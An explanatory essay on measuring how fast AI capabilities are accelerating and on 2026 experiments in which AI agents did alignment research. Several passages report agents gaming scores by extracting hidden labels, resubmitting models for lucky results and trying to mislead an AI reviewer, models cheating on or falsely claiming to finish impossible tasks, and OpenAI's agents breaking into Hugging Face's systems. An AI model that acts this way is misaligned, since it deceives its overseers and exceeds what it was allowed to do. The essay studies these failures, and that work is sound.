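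Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks METR is worried about. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stands against its safety policy.

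METR depends on AI companies for access, and they also let it use their models for free in its research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment from the companies and is funded by donations. METR was also willing to criticise Anthropic, saying that the public version of the company's August risk report had understated how much progress was accelerating.

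It is hard to say whether a company would want such a result to show fast progress. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like that. But fast progress could also make commitments in the company's safety policy take effect sooner and strengthen the case for regulation.

### Faster than when?

How much a trend has accelerated depends on the curve people fit to it. Suppose an index stands at 100, 108, 120 and 136 in four successive years. These invented scores support at least three answers:

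| Fitted curve | Rate at the start | Rate at the end | Speed-up | Forecast for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 12 points a year | 12 points a year | none | 146 |
| Two lines that change at the second score | 8 | 14 | 1.75 times | 149 |
| A smooth quadratic curve | 6 | 18 | 3 times | 156 |

The quadratic curve passes exactly through all four points, but a flexible curve can also fit chance variation, so a close fit doesn't show that the curve captures the real trend. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted scores they hadn't been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process. It did this for four measures of capability: its own index, METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML,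 a set of machine-learning problems.

Two separate straight lines best predicted the first three of these measures, one for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and one for other models. Reasoning models brought an immediate jump in scores and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. This may be because models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, a setting developers haven't trained for as heavily. It may also be because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

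Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two straight lines, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise rate. The choice of curve greatly affects forecasts, because with two lines progress speeds up once and then continues at a constant rate, while a hyperbola, one of the other curves, rises to infinity by a fixed date.

This matters for METR's comparison because its baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, includes the months when reasoning models arrived. Suppose Anthropic's index rose 8 points a year in the first half of that period and 16 in the second, an average of 12. A later rate of 22.8 would be 1.9 times the average but only about 1.4 times the rate just before October 2025. METR acknowledges a similar problem, that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

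Epoch AI's analysis also weakens the argument that only AI assistance could explain a lasting acceleration. Reasoning models seem to have sped up progress for a long time rather than causing a single jump, and Epoch AI suggests this happened because developers changed how they train and run models. Another change of that kind could also cause a lasting acceleration. METR may have ruled this out with the evidence Anthropic removed, but readers can't tell.

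OpenAI's figures show a much smaller acceleration. On its internal version of the Epoch index, the frontier it tracks has advanced by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 1.2 times Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI may have sped up less than Anthropic, but the comparison period is also different. Epoch AI's estimate starts after reasoning models had appeared, so it leaves out the slower progress before them.

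The choice of baseline also affects when one of Anthropic's safety commitments applies. According to Cotra, Anthropic's policy defines "dramatic" acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI automation as a plausible cause. Past that threshold, Anthropic plans stronger measures against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its own AI development. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already passed it. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the example with 8 and 16 points, a company could measure a speed-up of 1.9 against the average and still be well short of twice its fastest earlier rate.

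### Released models and easily checked tasks

Outsiders who use only public models see less acceleration. The system card for Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's released models, gave a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because METR included newer internal models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. thezvi says that without the internal models, a reader could plausibly argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

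Anyone who combines internal and public models also has to date them all the same way. Suppose companies release models six months after training ends, and two models finished training a year apart. If an analyst dates the older one by its release and the newer one by the end of its training, a year of progress will seem to have taken six months.

Another weakness of capability indices is that they rely on tasks with easily checked answers. Epoch AI warns that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers can check answers in these fields automatically and use the results to train their models, so other abilities may have improved more slowly. METR says the AECI could therefore exaggerate the real improvement.

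In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI to argue that benchmarks overstate what agents can do in real work. On OpenAI's real research tasks, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's time horizon predicted. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them. This is good evidence that benchmark scores overstate how much agents can do unaided in everyday research, but weaker evidence about the pace of research, because a researcher can benefit a lot from an agent that needs correcting. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which he says has released less than OpenAI.

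OpenAI has proposed a measure that doesn't need marked tasks. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each token that came next. A model that assigns every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better.

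thezvi objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a text into 100 tokens and has a perplexity of 8. A second model predicts the whole text equally well but splits it into 80 longer tokens, so its perplexity is 8^(100/80), or about 13.5. Companies could correct for this by measuring per character instead.

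Perplexity misses gains from later training, and this omission is harder to correct for. OpenAI measures perplexity after a model's initial training on text, before the training that teaches it to reason and use tools. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although OpenAI trained them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A change in perplexity could therefore greatly overstate or understate a company's overall progress.

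### More work on alignment

All of these results are about capabilities. A rising AECI means that models complete more tasks, and a model that got better at hiding misconduct could also raise the score. Item response theory could combine thousands of alignment test results into a similar index, but it can't correct for a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

OpenAI's count of documented workweeks on safety and alignment is the closest of these figures to alignment research. It rose by 77% from January to September 2026, the largest absolute increase among the company's main research areas. Some of the increase came from new staff and some from researchers who moved from other work. Growth picked up after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

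The 77% figure measures effort, so useful findings may have risen by more, by less or not at all. Safety also covers more than alignment, and the category may include securing the systems in which agents run. Even if all the extra effort had gone into alignment, it might not keep pace with capabilities. Suppose alignment research was on course to be ready in four years, just as dangerous systems arrived. If capabilities progress doubles in speed, those systems arrive in two years, and alignment research must also go twice as fast to be ready in time. A 77% increase in workweeks would fall short of that even if every added week were as productive as the earlier ones.

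## Can AI systems speed up alignment research itself?

Alignment research may not be able to keep pace with faster capabilities research through hiring alone, but AI agents could do some of the work. In several 2026 experiments, agents worked on alignment problems or similar research questions. They did very well when a computer could score their work, but much worse when experts had to judge it.

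### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to train AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers study a small version of this problem by using a weak language model in place of the people. The weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. If the strong model simply copies its teacher, it will learn the mistakes too. Researchers want it to draw on what it already knows and end up better than its teacher. They measure this as

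performance gap recovered = (achieved − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "achieved" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and "ceiling" is the accuracy it would reach if trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a strong model that reaches 70% has recovered (70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or half, of the gap.

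*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment, published by Anthropic in April 2026, in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train the strong model. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The agents proposed ideas, trained models and shared their findings, then sent predictions to a server that scored them against the correct labels.

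Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 0.23 of the gap, while the agents recovered 0.97 in five days. In the example above, those results correspond to 64.6% and 79.4% accuracy.

The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would work only 112 hours, but at $150 an hour, the rate a later Anthropic study paid researchers, they would cost $16,800. So the agents seem to have achieved about four times as much for similar money, although the people were adjusting existing methods and the agents were free to invent new ones.

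In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), people still helped by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they did almost three times as well as the people. Prescribing a detailed workflow made the agents do worse.

### How the agents gamed the score

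The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On a coding task, where the model had to judge whether programs were correct, an agent ran the programs to find out. Agents also extracted hidden labels from the server by changing one prediction, resubmitting the whole set and checking whether the score rose.

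Anthropic says it caught and disqualified such entries. But Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the set-up. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, which let them try many random starting points for training and keep whichever happened to score best. The 0.97 score therefore comes from a test the agents had practised on, so results on other tasks are better evidence.

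Those results were mixed. The agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on code. The code score was about double what people had achieved. Another method recovered 0.75 of the gap on maths but made the model worse on code.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report shows that it had scored 0.78 on the original task, well below the best. The researchers suspect that they adapted the method badly. A single trial of a weaker method is little evidence about the whole approach, but Anthropic still had no evidence that the agents' ideas could improve a production model.

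### Repairing ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026, set agents a more practical task. They had to train models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request wrapped in a jailbreak |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
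| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions to gain an advantage |
| Deception | Says something it knows is false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success |
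| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on a small, publicly available model. Each method they tried got about half an hour of training on one processor. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. A method failed if it significantly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

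Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On every benchmark, the score was

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

This measure resembles the one in the April experiment, except that its ceiling is a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 0.4, 0.4 and 0.05 of the gap, the ordinary average is 0.28 but the geometric mean is only 0.2. A method that makes no progress on any one of the benchmarks scores zero, so an agent can't succeed by neglecting the hardest one.

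The researchers also tested the methods on a benchmark hidden from the agents, where the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. They used this benchmark to pick one of the leading methods for each failure, then tested it with Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, in conversations of up to five turns. The models misbehaved less for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to new cases.

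This is stronger evidence than the April result, because the Petri scores weren't used to choose the methods. But the agents didn't eliminate the failures. In two comparisons on sycophancy, for example, the full set-up closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

### Agents against 28 researchers

The same study collected ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they produced 30, covering seven of the ten failures. The research team implemented every idea and trained the model three times with each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

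The paper doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw how their ideas performed and so could not revise them. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure and learned from the results. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. A person who had seen that an idea made the model worse at mathematics might have fixed the idea in an afternoon.

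The agents' result also includes some luck, since it is the best of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. A fairer test would compare people's ideas with the agents' first attempts, or let people revise their ideas as often as the agents did.

The team also started 30 runs from a human idea, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that agents don't need an expert to choose a direction for this kind of task. It doesn't suggest that human ideas are useless, because all the agents had read the same published research.

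An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and none of those became a reported result. In most cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved its plans. The true number may be higher, since the monitor may have missed some cheating.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, this version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 examples. But it had spent those hours trying to raise the model's score on that same audit, so the result is weaker evidence of real improvement than the earlier Petri tests.

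Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) has a broader title than the paper it announced. The paper's phrase "well-characterized" is an important limit, because the agents could only work on failures that people already knew how to measure.

### Two questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that no formula could score. In July they had agents redo the research behind two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference, starting from each paper's main question. One or more of each paper's original authors reviewed what the agent wrote. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers weren't public yet.

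One question, which is close to alignment, was how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving unfamiliar kinds of data. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 for its own running costs, separate credits for experiments, and six days, including a one-day extension.

The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the other a 1.

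The agents did all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to the ones they had started with themselves. But the agents gave up on good ideas too quickly. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it was looking for could work. Its tests were small and used artificial changes to the data, so a good approach could easily have failed them.

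The agents also made poor use of criticism. The AI reviewers they consulted noticed many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent abandoned its approach and started again. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. The new agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, but its paper had most of the same weaknesses. The failures therefore don't seem to be specific to one company's model or one set of tools.

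### Were the reviewers fair?

The reviewers were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI system had written the papers, and had spent months developing their own answers to the same questions. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they disclose this as a possible bias. Two of them, Kapoor and Narayanan, write in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that they would like people who disagree with them to help run future tests.

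The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting either paper, which gives some support to the verdicts, though it might have rejected any paper. A more serious gap is that no person attempted the same questions in six days. The original work took months, so a good researcher with the agents' deadline might also have written a paper that the reviewers rejected. The study shows that the agents fell short of a conference paper, but not how they compare with a person given the same time.

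Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports on a much larger study, in which 936 agents each produced a paper over 12 weeks, on subjects that included interpretability and training language models. In a blind comparison with human papers, the agents' papers scored higher for rigour and clarity but lower for novelty and significance. Only 20% of the agents' papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human ones.

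A language model gave the ratings for novelty and significance, so human reviewers' prejudice can't explain them, though the model may have had its own biases. The high marks for rigour are harder to trust, because the study found that AI reviewers given only the text missed errors that running the code revealed.

### What a score makes possible

The agents in the July and August studies used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference in the model's ability can't explain the contrast. A score makes up for an agent's poor judgement if the agent can easily try another idea. An agent in August could choose badly a hundred times and still find something that worked, whereas each agent in July had to produce one paper, and one bad decision on the first day could spoil it.

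Anthropic suggests that trying many ideas may compensate for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work. That seems right for quick experiments. Five agents can finish 150 half-hour training runs in about 15 hours. But if a failure appears only after a model has worked on something for three days, the same number of runs takes them 90 days. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* warns that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities for this reason.

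The score also has to track what people care about. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better on one test also tended to behave better in real use, even though some were more careful in real use than in the test. A test like that can help people choose between models even when it gives the wrong rate of misbehavior. But the link between test scores and real behavior may weaken if agents spend days looking for anything that raises the score.

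The studies also differed in their subjects, software and number of attempts, so the contrast is suggestive but not a controlled comparison. Researchers could run a more controlled comparison by giving two groups of agents the same problem and letting only one group see its score. They could then measure how much the feedback helped by scoring both groups on a hidden test at the end.

None of these experiments measured how much faster a team of alignment researchers works with agents. The speedup depends on how much of the work agents can take over, which nobody knows. By the bottleneck formula, the team would be 1.4 times as fast if agents did 30% of the work instantly and without supervision, 5 times as fast if they did 80%, and 10 times as fast if they did 90%. Supervision would reduce the gain, although Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time checking the agents' solutions than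 they would have needed to devise the solutions themselves.

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) argues for separately tracking experimental research, conceptual research, and work on making particular systems more aligned, because each needs something different from automation. The August study mainly did the third kind of work. Its agents found training methods that reduced known faults, but they did not need to work out what alignment would require of a much more capable system.

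### Plausible but worthless research

Experts could see that the July papers were bad. A more dangerous failure would be research that convinces experts but is either wrong or useless for aligning powerful systems. Some alignment researchers call such work "slop". *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that agents could produce it without intending to deceive.

Training on human approval may teach agents to avoid only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for. The paper's example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", from which the model under test could infer what the researchers are testing for. Agents may later design the measures of alignment as well, and a flaw in one measure would affect every project that used it.

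The amount of research adds to the problem. Suppose a field produces 10 papers a month, one of which has a serious error, and careful reviewers catch 90% of such errors. About one bad paper gets through every ten months. If agents produce 150 papers a month with the same error rate, and hurried reviewers catch only half of the errors, between seven and eight bad papers get through every month. The number of undetected errors has grown 75-fold from a 15-fold increase in output and less careful review.

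In most sciences, later experiments would expose many of these errors. The paper warns that developers might release a dangerous system based on mistaken research before that happens.

The evidence for this worry is still indirect. The paper cites company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. The testers could easily catch this because they knew the tasks were impossible. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to mislead in their agents' work, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the results didn't support them. But those reviewers had months of experience with the exact question, which few people checking a large volume of AI research would have.

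### Using checkable work to check the rest

Anthropic's researchers chose the weak-to-strong problem partly because it might help with this. If agents discover much better ways to train a strong model from weak supervision, people could use those methods to train agents on vaguer tasks, such as judging whether a research plan is good. Carlsmith similarly hopes that experiments will lead to better ways of judging arguments.

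The formula for the recovered gap needs a ceiling that comes from correct labels, and nobody has correct labels for whether an argument about a future system's safety is sound. A method that recovers 97% of the gap on chat preferences might recover most of it or none of it on safety arguments, and researchers couldn't calculate which. The April results are a reason for caution, because one method did well on maths but made the model worse on code.

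Checkable work could still help even if it transfers imperfectly. For example, a tool that helped reviewers catch 60% of serious errors instead of 40% would be valuable. People mainly disagree about whether such tools would keep catching errors as agents got better at producing work that reviewers like.

### A test that could separate the two views

Researchers could test this on settled questions whose answers the agents and reviewers don't know, as they could with debate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests using recently finished projects or problems that only experts can judge. It also proposes having one team direct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help.

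An experiment could combine these ideas. Agents would first build reviewing tools using only tasks that can be scored reliably. Reviewers would then judge a mixture of sound and flawed papers on other questions, some with the tools and some without. Finally, the organisers would train the agents to win the reviewers' approval and have the agents write new papers on questions with known answers.

Suppose reviewers approve 40% of papers before this training and 70% afterwards. If the pessimists are right, the share of approved papers that are correct will fall, because the agents will mostly have learned what reviewers like. The optimists expect that share to hold steady or rise for reviewers who have the tools.

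The experiment would have to be fairly large. It would need about 95 independent reviews of flawed papers with the tools, and as many without, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 40% to 60% in the share of flawed papers caught. Success would be only moderate evidence that the tools help with unsettled questions. Failure would be more informative, because tools that can't help reviewers find errors the organisers already know about are unlikely to help them find errors nobody has noticed.
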